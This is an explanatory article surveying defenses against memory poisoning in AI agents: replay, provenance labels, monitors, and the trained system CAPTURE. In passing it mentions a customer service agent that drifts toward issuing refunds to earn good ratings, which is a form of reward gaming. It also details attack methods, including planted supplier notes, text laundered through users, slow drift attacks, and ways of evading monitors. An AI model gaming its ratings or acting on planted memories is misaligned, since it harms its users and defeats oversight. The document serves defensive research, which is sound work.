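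The average interaction was 0.18, so the two separate effects must add up to about 0.65, or 0.33 each. Removing one fragment therefore had about two thirds of the effect of removing both. This means that removing memories one at a time can expose an attack made of fragments, as long as the agent needs all of them. It may also point to a true and useful remark, such as the one about the faster system.

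Fragments are a bigger problem for DriftGuard's kind of replay. A model told to remove harmful instructions will probably find none in a remark about speed, so the rewritten memory will have the same effect as the original. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions between memories. The trained detector may still catch some copies of a planted rule. In one of their examples, three of the four retrieved memories carried such a rule, and DriftGuard flagged all three, although rewriting only one would probably not have prevented the harm.

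An owner could also test removing items in combination. *Causal Agent Replay* uses *Shapley values*, which average an item's effect over every order in which the items could be removed. If either of two copies is enough to cause the harm, removing the first changes nothing and removing the second prevents the harm. Averaging over both orders gives each copy half the effect.

But the number of combinations grows quickly as the memory grows. A memory with 100 entries has 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair three times takes 14,850 reruns. Even removing one memory at a time takes many runs. If an order retrieves four memories, replaying it three times without each one and three times with the original memory takes 15 runs. At 20 orders a day, that is 300 runs a day. Longer tasks take more computation because each run has to repeat all the later steps. Gao and colleagues' replay analysis took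 about 11 days on four graphics processors, while testing their whole benchmark with every defense took about three days.

A replay, like the fixed daily tasks, can reveal a planted memory only if the memory affects the task. Gao and colleagues found that removing memories that become active only in certain situations lowered the score by 0.41 in those situations and by about 0.17 in ordinary ones.

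### A cause is not a motive

Suppose replay shows that the assistant would have bought paper from another vendor without the memory entry "This vendor is our preferred supplier." That entry could have come from the user, the vendor or the assistant's own summaries. If the text and everything else in the context are the same, replay gives the same result in all three cases, so it can't show where the entry came from.

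The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided beforehand what counts as harm. Tan and colleagues counted a purchase as harmful only if the shopping agent bought the attacker's product. Ahad and colleagues searched for details that company rules prohibited. Pan and colleagues could record "attack removal" because their benchmarks specify the attacker's goal. The purchasing assistant's owner has no such definition of harm. The same order from the vendor could be what the user wanted or the result of an attack by the vendor.

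DriftGuard also relies on a judgment about harm when it rewrites a memory, because it instructs the rewriting model to remove malicious, unsafe or task-hijacking content and keep useful facts. A sentence naming a preferred supplier could belong in either category. If the model keeps the sentence, replay can't reveal its effect, but if the model removes it, a user's real preference will look like a cause of drift.

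Benign drift can produce the same evidence as adversarial conditioning. Removing the record of the highly rated refund might stop the customer service agent from issuing more refunds, even though no outsider wrote that record. If a company really required customer numbers in its reports, Counterfactual Composition Testing would identify that policy as the reason they appear.

Replay still narrows the investigation from hundreds of entries to one. The owner can then check that entry's source, if the memory system recorded it, or show the entry to the user and ask whether it is right.

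## Does knowing where a memory came from settle the matter?

If replay traces the purchasing assistant's behavior to the entry "This vendor is our preferred supplier," the owner still has to find out who put it there. The best evidence is *provenance*, the record of where a memory came from and how it reached the agent. A note that came from the vendor's product sheet is far more suspicious than one the user typed. But provenance doesn't settle the matter, because users sometimes pass on an attacker's text, and outside documents sometimes contain changes the user wants. Many memory systems also lose the record before anyone needs it.

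### Why the wording isn't enough

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit for any filter that sees text but not its source. Suppose the filter accepts a legitimate record with probability *p*<sub>L</sub> and an attacker's imitation with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>. Then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well the best possible test could tell legitimate and forged text apart. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a filter that accepts 95% of legitimate records must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. An attacker who copies the style of ordinary supplier notes can bring the distance close to zero, at which point improving the filter won't help.

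### What a label should record

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, attach a detailed label to every memory entry. For the vendor's note, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Writer | The assistant |
| Source | A fingerprint of the vendor's product sheet |
| Context | A fingerprint of everything the model was given when it wrote the note |
| Time | March 3, 10:42 |
| Trust level | Derived from an untrusted source |
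| Parent entries | The earlier memories that the note draws on, each with a weight for its influence |

A fingerprint here is a short code, computed from a text, that changes if the text changes. A digital signature over the whole record reveals later tampering.

Knowing who wrote a memory does not settle whether an attacker influenced it. When an agent summarizes an attacker's web page, the agent is the one who wrote the summary, so its signature is valid. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, a defense that checked only signatures failed against two of three kinds of attack.

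The software around the model has to write the label, because otherwise a planted text could mark itself as trustworthy. In the design of *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), for example, no stored content can raise its own trust level. Someone who can alter the records can still defeat the system. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which tracks each entry's writer, route and parent entries, assumes that nobody forges these records.

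A source can also be reliable for one purpose and not for another. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. Likewise, the product sheet may be a good source for the vendor's prices, but it provides no evidence of the user's preferences.

### How labels get lost

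Dash and colleagues report that current agents cannot robustly track where their memories came from, and that this tracking often fails when agents summarize. Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations to measure this failure. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or preference; in the other, the same statement came only from a tool, a document or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. They then had seven models turn the conversations into memories, using each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions.

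In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided this error only by saving none of the unendorsed statements. On average, the systems left out 74% of these statements, saved 8% with their status intact and saved 18% as if they had more authority. About two thirds of the saved statements therefore appeared to have more authority than they did.

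When a memory gave no hint of its source, agents acted on it about as often when the user had not authorized the action (50.3% of cases) as when the user had (49.4%). Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory could authorize reduced them to 5.8%, and agents still carried out 53.9% of the authorized actions.

Those labels were correct by design. In a full run, where another model worked out the labels, unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while authorized ones stayed about the same, going from 139 to 140. The attackers in this benchmark didn't adapt to the labels, so a determined one might do better.

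Another problem is that the summaries agents write when a conversation outgrows the context can be attributed to the user. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 of these summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted every one as a message from the user.

To see what this could lead to, they used Progent, a research tool that sets an agent's permissions based on the latest user message. They had it set permissions for every request instead of once per session. In one test, the user had named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. Progent permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the rules and 59% with another when it worked from the summary. It never permitted the payment when it worked from the user's own words.

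Labels can also disappear without an attacker. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that rebuilt each merged entry's label from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of past experiences that supported the entry. The system also sometimes counted the same experience twice, which made an entry look better supported than it was. The developers now run an automatic test to check that merging preserves the counts.

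### Labels that end with the session

*Information-flow control* is an older security technique that labels data by how far it can be trusted and carries the labels along as a program combines the data. FIDES, a defense for AI agents, uses it within a session. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES on 110 combinations of a planted policy document and a model. It worked almost every time in the session in which the document arrived. But it kept its labels in that session's working memory, and in 101 of the 110 cases the label was gone when a later session retrieved the document, and the attack succeeded. In the other nine, the document did no harm in either session.

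Their own defense stores the label "external" in the database next to the document. When an agent retrieves the document, a simple text rule removes any instruction to include particular data fields. The defense blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, or 98 of 101 excluding the nine harmless cases.

The defense can fail even when the label survives. In a separate test with health records, the label survived in all 16 cases involving two of the models, but the defense stopped only one attack. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the clinical vocabulary in the models' earlier outputs, which is also how they explain the attacks that replay missed. They acknowledge that an attacker could reword the instruction to get past the text rule, and that a summary of the document would be stored as internal, without the warning label.

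They also tested *A-MemGuard*, a defense that compares a memory with related ones and flags it if they lead to conflicting conclusions. It blocked 8 of 10 legitimate compliance documents and caught only 7 of 14 planted ones. In contrast, the *A-MemGuard* paper reports that the defense reduced attacks by over 95% with little effect on normal use.

Both results may be accurate, since Ahad and colleagues tested rival defenses on documents they had collected themselves, chosen to read like genuine company policy and to get past filters. Ten legitimate documents are also too few to give a precise error rate. The FIDES result mainly shows that a defense designed for single sessions doesn't protect memory between them. *PerMIT* (2026) makes a similar point about another comparison, in which a defense modeled on FIDES treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted. That defense's failures don't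 show that every version would fail.

### How far distrust should spread

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an agent can lose track of where an outsider's text came from. The agent can summarize the text in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or several planted entries can look like independent confirmation of one another. With no defense, these methods succeeded in 68% of cases across eight models. A filter that judged content did not reduce that rate, but a defense that tried to infer what each entry was derived from reduced it to 47%.

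Louck's system stopped all of the attacks. It records the channel through which each text arrives and treats anything derived from an untrusted text as untrusted. An untrusted memory entry can lead to a payment or a similar action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that specific action. The attacker in these tests couldn't forge the channel labels, which makes the perfect score less surprising.

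Distrusting too many memories makes an agent useless. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the trust level of the least trusted source in the conversation, unauthorized actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorized ones. Louck's agents remained useful because untrusted information had a legitimate way to gain authority. Without it, they completed 77% of tasks instead of 96%.

Ouyang and Hou instead label a memory untrusted only if an untrusted source strongly influenced it. Each link between a memory and its parent has a weight, and the label carries over if the weight is above a threshold. In their simulation, the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further rewriting, so after the fifth rewriting it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the note would stay untrusted through four rewritings and lose the label at the fifth. A patient attacker could wait for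 this, so the threshold has to allow for the number of rewritings an entry may go through.

### Clues in writing and retrieval patterns

Even if the labels don't identify an outsider, records of how the agent writes and uses its memories can reveal something unusual.

Ahad and colleagues measured how widely agents used each document, a method they call *retrieval concentration monitoring*. Their three agents searched the memory with different kinds of questions. A normal document came up for at most one kind, while a planted one came up for all three, because it had to reach every agent. This separated 18 planted documents from 8 harmless ones perfectly, but with so few harmless documents, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%. The method would also flag harmless documents that are widely used, such as the company's delivery address, which the purchasing assistant needs for almost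 every order.

They also rewrote planted documents in 25 ways to make them harder to notice. Eleven versions escaped the monitor, but the changes that hid them also stopped the attack from working. However, an attacker could use several narrow documents, one for each agent. The monitor would probably never flag a note that concerns only printer paper, because the note is already narrow.

Other attacks leave traces when they write to memory. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) examines the entries an agent retrieves together and measures how many pairs were written close together in time, how much the writers overlap, and how many entries come from the same context. In the paper's example, an agent retrieves four entries to answer whether a vegan can eat a Reuben sandwich. In three of them the answer is yes, and the same writer wrote all three in the same session within four seconds.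 Their combined score of 0.91 exceeds the limit of 0.78, so MemShield flags them without checking their content.

If the score is below the limit, a language model judges each entry. The researchers set the judge's threshold on *N* = 30 harmless batches, which guarantees an average false-alarm rate of at most

$$0.05 + \frac{1}{N+1} = 0.05 + \frac{1}{31} \approx 8.2\%.$$

The guarantee assumes that new harmless batches resemble those 30. Deshmukh and Das write in their abstract that the whole system stays within this bound, but the measured rate was 9.6%, and it was above 10% in 23 of 48 test settings. This is probably because the bound covers only the judge. The check on writers and times adds its own false alarms, since its limit is set so that about 5% of harmless batches exceed it.

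MemShield caught 99% of the coordinated attacks, but 47% when attackers varied the writers, times and contexts together. It does not cover single planted notes, because there is nothing to compare them with. A user importing an old supplier list would trigger it, and so might the agent's own memory maintenance, which can write many entries in one night.

A third clue is the order of the agent's actions. An agent has to read an address that an attacker planted in memory before it can send data there. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found a memory read before the sending step in all 289 successful attacks on agents that read their memory through logged tool calls. Where the software adds memories to the context automatically, the log contains no such read. OpenClaw loads memories both ways, so whether the read appears in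 the log would depend on which file held the address. An owner can fix this by logging automatic retrievals too.

But harmless tasks follow the same order. An assistant that looks up a colleague's address and sends an email also reads its memory first, and the pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. Checking whether the recipient was outside the company didn't solve the problem, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version, titled *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*, but has since withdrawn that advice.

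### When source and intent come apart

Even a perfect label records only a memory's source, not the intention behind it. Suppose the vendor's sales representative emails the user some "recommended settings for AI assistants," and the user pastes them into the chat in good faith. The label will correctly identify the user as the source. In this *laundering through the user*, an outsider's text gains the user's authority because the user passes it on.

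Most defenses let such text through. Fei and colleagues explicitly count pasted text as the user's own, and Zhan and colleagues treat whatever the user states as authorized. *PerMIT* requires several verified users to endorse a memory before it gains authority, but honest users can still endorse a planted memory by mistake. The companies that Microsoft caught exploited the same weakness with links that filled in the user's request.

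An owner could record whether the user typed the text, pasted it or opened a link that filled it in. That would expose the links and many pasted notes, but not a vendor's claim that the user repeats in their own words. It is also debatable whether that last case is an attack, because the answer depends on what the user understood, which the record wouldn't show. A user who read the vendor's arguments and agreed with them was simply persuaded, but if the user didn't realize that the text would steer every future order, the vendor has conditioned the assistant.

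The opposite case is just as ordinary. A user may tell the assistant to follow a new supply contract that names the vendor. The user wants the change, but the vendor's name comes from an outside document. Fei and colleagues show that authenticating the user's words doesn't help when the user leaves a detail to a document. In that case, only authenticating the document's source can distinguish a real contract from a perfect forgery.

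| Recorded origin | Likely explanation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Legitimate update | The user passed on the vendor's text |
| The agent's summary of the user's messages | Benign drift | One of the messages contained pasted text |
| An outside document | Adversarial conditioning | The user wanted the assistant to follow it |
| The agent's summary of mixed sources | Unclear | The summary may combine a real preference with a planted claim |

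Knowing where a note came from still narrows the search. If the note traces back only to messages the user typed, the owner can concentrate on the summaries. If it traces back to the product sheet, the owner can show the user the passage it came from and ask whether they wanted the assistant to follow it.

Provenance also lets the owner undo the damage. If each entry links to the sources it came from, the owner can delete the original note and every later entry derived from the product sheet. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* also keeps earlier versions of entries before major revisions, so an owner could restore a summary from before March 3 without changing unrelated memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that summaries usually destroy these links first. Without them, the owner may have to restore the whole memory to an earlier date and lose everything the assistant has learned since.

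## How well does a system trained to separate the two perform?

A program can learn from labeled examples to weigh the source of a text together with everything else the agent knows about its user. CAPTURE, which Hossain and colleagues released in September 2026, tests this idea most directly. In their main test, 11.5% of planted preferences changed the agent's responses, while the agent followed 83.5% of the user's genuine changes in preference. But when the attacker knew the system, 24.7% of planted preferences changed the responses, about the same as for a simple rule that accepts only what comes from the user.

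### A limit for simple rules

Suppose the purchasing assistant has stored "No preferred supplier" and then reads "Always buy from this vendor." A simple rule could check how long ago the user last confirmed the old entry and which channel the new text came through. The table gives invented figures for how often each combination occurs.

| What the rule can see | Genuine changes | Planted claims | Difference (points) |
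|---|---|---|---|
| From the user; old entry confirmed in the past month | 30% | 5% | +25 |
| From the user; old entry confirmed earlier | 50% | 15% | +35 |
| From a document; old entry confirmed in the past month | 5% | 35% | −30 |
| From a document; old entry confirmed earlier | 15% | 45% | −30 |

The total variation distance, which also set the limit for filters that read only the wording, is half the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs:

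$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)| = \frac{0.25 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.30}{2} = 0.6$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the shares of genuine changes and planted claims in each row. The best rule accepts everything from the user, which lets in 80% of genuine changes and 20% of planted claims, a gap of 60 points. No other rule has a larger gap, because this one accepts exactly the rows where *P* is greater than *Q*.

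Hossain and colleagues prove the general version. For any rule that reads only recency and source,

$$\text{planted claims accepted} + \text{genuine changes rejected} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In the theorem, δ is the smallest distance an attacker can achieve by choosing when and through which channel to plant a claim. If δ is 0.6, the two error rates add up to at least 40%, so a rule that accepts only 5% of planted claims must reject at least 35% of genuine changes.

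To measure the distance for their own attacks, the researchers paired 480 conversations containing a genuine change with 480 containing a planted claim. They matched the pairs by topic, type of belief and position in the conversation, which made these cases harder than average. The distance was about 0.335, so the two error rates of any such rule had to add up to at least 66.5%. A rule that accepted only text from the user had about the minimum total error, accepting 20.8% of the planted claims and rejecting 45.6% of the genuine changes.

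### Using the history or asking the user

The limit applies only to rules that use just recency and source, so a rule that uses the whole history can avoid it. For example, two texts may arrive through the same channel, equally long after the user last confirmed the old entry, but only one may fit the user's earlier habit of switching between two vendors. Against a fixed attacker, the best rule that uses the history is never worse than the best one that doesn't. It is strictly better if, for some combinations of recency and source, the history sometimes indicates a genuine change and sometimes a planted claim.

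Tests on the matched pairs found this in 12 of 32 combinations. A separate classifier that read the history had error rates totaling about 33%, half the limit for simple rules. That result holds for one set of attacks, and an attacker who can read the conversation may be able to imitate the history as well.

The other way is to ask the user. Let κ be the cost of a question, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision, and ε the chance that the answer is wrong. If planted claims and genuine changes are equally common, asking every time beats any rule that never asks, provided that

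$$\kappa + \varepsilon < \frac{1 - \delta}{2}.$$

When δ is 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.2. If 8% of answers are wrong, asking a question is worthwhile as long as it is less than 12% as bad as a mistake.

Asking only in doubtful cases is better still. The best guess is wrong 14%, 23%, 13% and 25% of the time in the four rows of the table above. If κ and ε add up to 0.17, the assistant should ask only in the second and fourth rows, which reduces the average loss from 0.20 to 0.16. This calculation counts only the current decision. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) also counts a question's expected effect on future tasks. For example, an answer about a preferred vendor could improve hundreds of later orders.

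The theorem assumes that an attacker can't influence the answer. But a user who has already pasted in the vendor's text may confirm it, and people can be unreliable when reporting their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI-written responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed them the response they had rejected. They didn't notice in 91% of those cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

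The participants were judging unfamiliar text, and most users probably know their suppliers better than the participants knew that text. Still, asking "Which vendor do you want for paper?" is safer than asking "You prefer this vendor, don't you?"

### How CAPTURE handles a new claim

CAPTURE uses both the history and questions to the user. A small language model first reads each new message, document or tool result and looks for a claim about the user's preferences. It records the claim, whether it applies everywhere or only to one area, whether it sounds permanent, and where it came from. About 70% of texts contain no such claim, so the model has to learn when to record nothing. In tests, it found 84% of the claims, and 88% of what it recorded was correct.

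A second component, which the researchers call the gate, keeps a running estimate of the user's state as a list of 256 numbers. Each new text changes the estimate at once. Between texts, it evolves according to a learned equation,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f_\theta(h),$$

where *h* is the estimate and *f* is a small neural network. The user may send forty messages in an afternoon and then nothing for nine days. A system that counts only messages would treat those nine days like the minute between two messages, but this equation lets short-lived information fade during the gap.

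The gate then assigns a probability to each of six actions.

| Action | When it fits in the purchasing example |
|---|---|
| Keep the old entry | The user jokes about buying everything from this vendor |
| Add a new entry | The user states a preference on a subject not yet in memory |
| Narrow the old entry | The user wants this vendor, but only for urgent orders |
| Revise the old entry | The user has moved all paper orders to this vendor |
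| Quarantine the claim | A product sheet names the vendor as the preferred supplier |
| Ask the user | The evidence doesn't clearly favor any of the other actions |

The gate triggers a question when the probabilities are spread too evenly. The researchers set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve turns, and the gate triggered one in 7.8% of turns.

Memory entries fall into three layers that fade at different rates. Ignoring a learned adjustment, confidence halves in about 69 days for a stable value, 7 days for a preference tied to one project, and about a day and a half for a passing goal. After nine silent days, 91%, 41% and 1% of that confidence remains. Replacing a stable entry takes two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session, so a single planted sentence can't replace it.

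The agent can't retrieve a quarantined claim. If nothing supports the claim within about two weeks, CAPTURE removes it from active memory. 58% of the blocked attacks ended this way. The system also uses counterfactual replay to check its explanations and drops any cited memory that made no difference to the response.

The full system adds about 2.5 seconds to each turn, compared with half a second for the simple source rule. The paper's introduction gives the added time as roughly 630 milliseconds, but that figure matches the time saved by removing only the gate.

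### A benchmark with both changes and attacks

To train and test the system, Hossain and colleagues built D-PREFGUARD, a set of 2,400 simulated conversations of 12 to 20 turns. Each of the 480 simulated users has one conversation of each type.

| Type of conversation | What happens | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | The user's preferences stay the same | Changes nothing |
| Drifting | Preferences change abruptly, gradually, back and forth, or only in some contexts | Follows the change |
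| Ambiguous | The user is sarcastic, makes a typo or gives only weak evidence | Doesn't record it as a new preference |
| Contaminated | An attacker plants a claim in a document, a summary or text that the user pastes in | Keeps the claim from affecting responses |
| Safety conflict | What the user wants conflicts with a safety rule | Follows the safety rule |

The researchers held out 480 conversations from 96 users for the final test. These conversations covered different topics and used different attack wordings from those in the training set, and a different family of language models wrote them.

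The program that generated the conversations also labeled each event with the correct action. Three people who had not helped build the benchmark checked 720 events and chose the same action as the program 83.6% of the time, so the labels were reasonably good but far from perfect.

### The main results

In the next table, "poisoning success" is the share of planted claims that the agent could retrieve and that then changed one of its responses. Recency-based memory favors the newest information. StateMem, a stronger version of this, replaces an old claim with any newer one that contradicts it and keeps the history. The provenance-only system accepts updates only from the user's channel. The Transformer, a standard type of neural network, had the same training labels and history as CAPTURE and could also ask questions, but it wrote to a simple memory without layers.

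| System | Poisoning success | Genuine updates followed | Ambiguous remarks wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-based memory | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Provenance-only | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Transformer with the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE did better than the provenance-only system on all three measures. Compared with recency-based memory, it reduced the poisoning success rate by 40 points and the rate of accepting genuine updates by about two points. An assistant can therefore be made harder to poison and still adapt to its owner.

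Most of the improvement came from training on labeled examples of both cases. Compared with StateMem, the Transformer reduced poisoning by about four fifths as much as CAPTURE did. CAPTURE and the Transformer showed no statistically reliable difference in choosing the right action on the 720 human-labeled events. CAPTURE's remaining advantage probably comes from its layered memory and its treatment of time.

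The source of a claim still mattered. Without it, poisoning attacks on CAPTURE succeeded 14 points more often, and without the gate they succeeded 22 points more often. Removing the ability to ask questions raised poisoning success by 5 points and reduced by 3.6 points the share of genuine updates that CAPTURE followed. When StateMem could ask questions within the same limit, poisoning success against it fell only from 34.8% to 30.5%, so asking the user helps, but a system also needs to judge well when to ask.

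The differences are less precise than they look. Hossain and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9.7% to 13.4% for CAPTURE's poisoning success. That is about the interval 1,152 independent attempts would give, but the test contained only 192, each repeated in six runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Where the advantage shrinks

CAPTURE's lead over the provenance-only system depends on the type of attack and on who designs it.

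| Attack | Provenance-only | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in an outside document or tool result | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Poisoned summary | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Text that the user pastes in | 43.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacks written by outside red-teamers | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Attacks by someone who knows CAPTURE | 22.1% | 24.7% |

The simple rule does slightly better on claims in outside documents, because the label alone is enough to reject them. Most of CAPTURE's advantage comes from text that an attacker wrote and the user pasted in, where the label identifies the user as the source. The benchmark counts all such text as an attack, even if the user has read it and agrees. Pasted text still accounted for half of the successful attacks against CAPTURE. Another 21% were slow attacks that repeated a small shift over many turns. The researchers write that these attacks are designed to be hard to distinguish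 from gradual drift, and they don't claim to have solved the problem.

The red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, were twelve paid volunteers from outside the project. They knew nothing about CAPTURE's design and wrote 240 attacks. CAPTURE still did best of the five systems tested, but poisoning attacks succeeded against it at a rate well above the 11.5% for the researchers' own attacks. A defense can easily look stronger than it is when its designers write the test.

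The attacker who knew the system succeeded 24.7% of the time, more than double the original rate, and with 38.1% of the pasted texts. The provenance-only system's rate was 22.1%, and the difference could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points in CAPTURE's favor to 7.2 points against it. CAPTURE's remaining advantage is that it follows more genuine updates, 83.5% compared with 74.1%.

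The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAPTURE, though, because the attacks used against both systems were tailored to CAPTURE. An attacker who knew the owner relied on the provenance-only rule could concentrate on pasted text, which already succeeds 43.6% of the time without any tailoring.

### Tests outside the benchmark

A system trained on simulated conversations may have learned patterns specific to the program that generated them. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested CAPTURE, without further training, on data from two other sources.

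The first was a benchmark of changing preferences from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026). It has 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. Events in the users' lives change their preferences, but the users don't restate them. In one example, a restaurant owner who liked encouragement in the form of stories runs for city council and now needs step-by-step plans.

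CAPTURE scored 0.72 for resolving contradictions, compared with 0.68 for the Transformer, 0.65 for StateMem and 0.58 for recency-based memory. At revising outdated beliefs, it scored 0.78, just behind recency-based memory at 0.79. That is unsurprising, since these histories contain no attacks and trusting the newest information is usually right. The provenance-only system scored just 0.57. (These scores aren't comparable with the main measure that Li and colleagues use, the share of five-option questions answered correctly, on which the best of 25 models reached 52.8%.)

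The second source was 40 people who used an assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks and labeled the preferences it had extracted. The researchers then replayed these histories to each system and added six attacks per person. Poisoning succeeded in 12% of cases with CAPTURE, 15% with the provenance-only system, 17% with the Transformer and 43% with recency-based memory. The 95% intervals for CAPTURE (7% to 18%) and the provenance-only system (9% to 22%) mostly overlap.

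CAPTURE's responses were also more useful, beating those of an assistant without memory 67.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the provenance-only system. But the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and whenever CAPTURE asked a question, it received the participant's stored label as a perfectly accurate answer. Neither test combined real users' histories with attacks by outsiders.

### A second trained system

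Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion a month later in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*. They trained a small language model to manage an agent's memory, using 400 artificial episodes built around one conversation. The model learned both to update facts that had changed and to keep out planted text. An answer counted as correct only if the model had also selected all the records it needed, and those records were up to date and free of attacks.

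| Memory manager | Ordinary questions | Questions about changed facts | Questions under attack | Attacked cases where a poisoned record was selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 92.2% |
| Mem0 (extracts and updates facts) | 42.4% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 70.2% |
| A-MEM (keeps every note) | 50.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Trained model | 57.3% | 28.5% | 34.0% | 59.6% |

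Only the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on all three kinds of question. *A-MemGuard*, the defense that compares related memories, raised the score under attack to 21.3% but lowered the score on ordinary questions to 33.3%, because it also discarded valid records.

Even so, the trained model selected a poisoned passage for most attacked questions. Each attacked question came with five poisoned passages, and selecting any one counted as a failure, whether or not it changed the answer, so this result doesn't show that the model is five times worse than CAPTURE. The test also had only 47 attacked questions, and the attacks did not adapt to the defense.

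The model performed better on the kinds of change it had seen in training. In those examples, a speaker reported a change in their own life. On a different benchmark, where a later fact simply replaces an earlier one, the trained model scored 28% and Mem0 scored 76%.

### What the tests leave out

CAPTURE learned to distinguish a user's new preference from a planted one. D-PREFGUARD has no conversations in which the agent's own summaries turn a casual remark into a rule, so it doesn't test whether CAPTURE could distinguish that kind of benign drift from an attack. The closest test used sarcasm and weak evidence, and 8.9% of the remarks entered memory as preferences.

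The conversations are also short. The longest has 20 turns. The purchasing assistant places that many orders in a day, and a patient attacker could spread a change over months. Slow attacks made up a fifth of the successful attacks even in these short conversations, and longer histories would make gradual changes easier to hide. CAPTURE's components run on a 3-billion-parameter model, and the agents it protected used 8-billion-parameter models, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models in commercial agents.

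Finally, both systems deal with facts and preferences, not the agent's own goals. A user can confirm a preference for a paper vendor, but when a customer service agent starts to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings, no one has stated a preference that CAPTURE could extract, quarantine or ask about.

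## How should alarms be acted on, given how rare attacks are?

Suppose a company provides the purchasing assistant to 10,000 customers, and ten of those assistants have a planted note in memory. A detector that finds 67% of the poisoned assistants and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones raises about 7 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alerts are real. If the company wiped an assistant's memory after every alert, it would clean up about seven poisoned assistants but erase what about 1,000 clean ones had learned. The company should therefore respond to most alerts with a simple step that is easy to undo, and take drastic steps only when it has more evidence.

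### Why most alerts are false

The detector's figures match those from one test of DriftGuard, in which Pan and colleagues scored individual memories rather than whole assistants. The number of poisoned assistants, ten, is made up, because nobody knows how many real agents have a planted memory. Microsoft counted attempts to plant one through promotional prompts, but not how many succeeded.

An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by the detector's recall (the share of attacks it finds) divided by its false-positive rate:

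$$\text{odds after the alert} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.67}{0.10} \approx \frac{1}{149}$$

Reducing false positives helps far more than improving recall. Even if the detector found all ten poisoned assistants, 99% of its alerts would still be wrong at the same false-positive rate. With its current recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 10 false alerts and 7 true ones, so about 40% would be real. The table gives the share of real alerts for other rates of compromise.

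| Poisoned assistants among 10,000 | Real alerts at a 10% false-positive rate | Real alerts at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 40% |
| 100 | 6% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 99% |

The company could estimate its own rate by thoroughly checking assistants picked at random. If it checked 3,000 and found no planted notes, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%, provided the check detects every planted note.

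A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without its unit. If DriftGuard wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories and an order retrieves four, about a third of all orders would trigger a false alert, assuming independent errors. For a monitor that runs continuously, the number of agents matters too. One false alarm per assistant every 500 days means 20 a day across 10,000 assistants. Reducing that to one a day requires raising the time between false alarms for each assistant to 10,000 days, or 200,000 orders. By Lorden's law, the delay in detecting a jump from 20% to 30% then grows from 16 to about 22 days. That increase is modest, but it would be much larger for a small shift.

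### When a response is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability of an attack given the evidence so far, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if there is an attack, and *C* its cost if there isn't. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of acting wrongly:

$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

When *p* is small, this is nearly the same as *pH* > *C*.

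Suppose a planted note would cost a customer 2,000 dollars in overpriced orders. The next table ranks the responses, using invented costs. For each response that can stop the harm, it gives the probability of an attack above which the response is worthwhile, assuming that response alone would prevent the whole loss.

| Response | Cost if there was no attack (dollars) | How easily it can be undone | Worthwhile above |
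|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | almost nothing | Nothing to undo | any probability |
| Quarantine the suspect entry | 20 | Fully, by restoring the entry | 1% |
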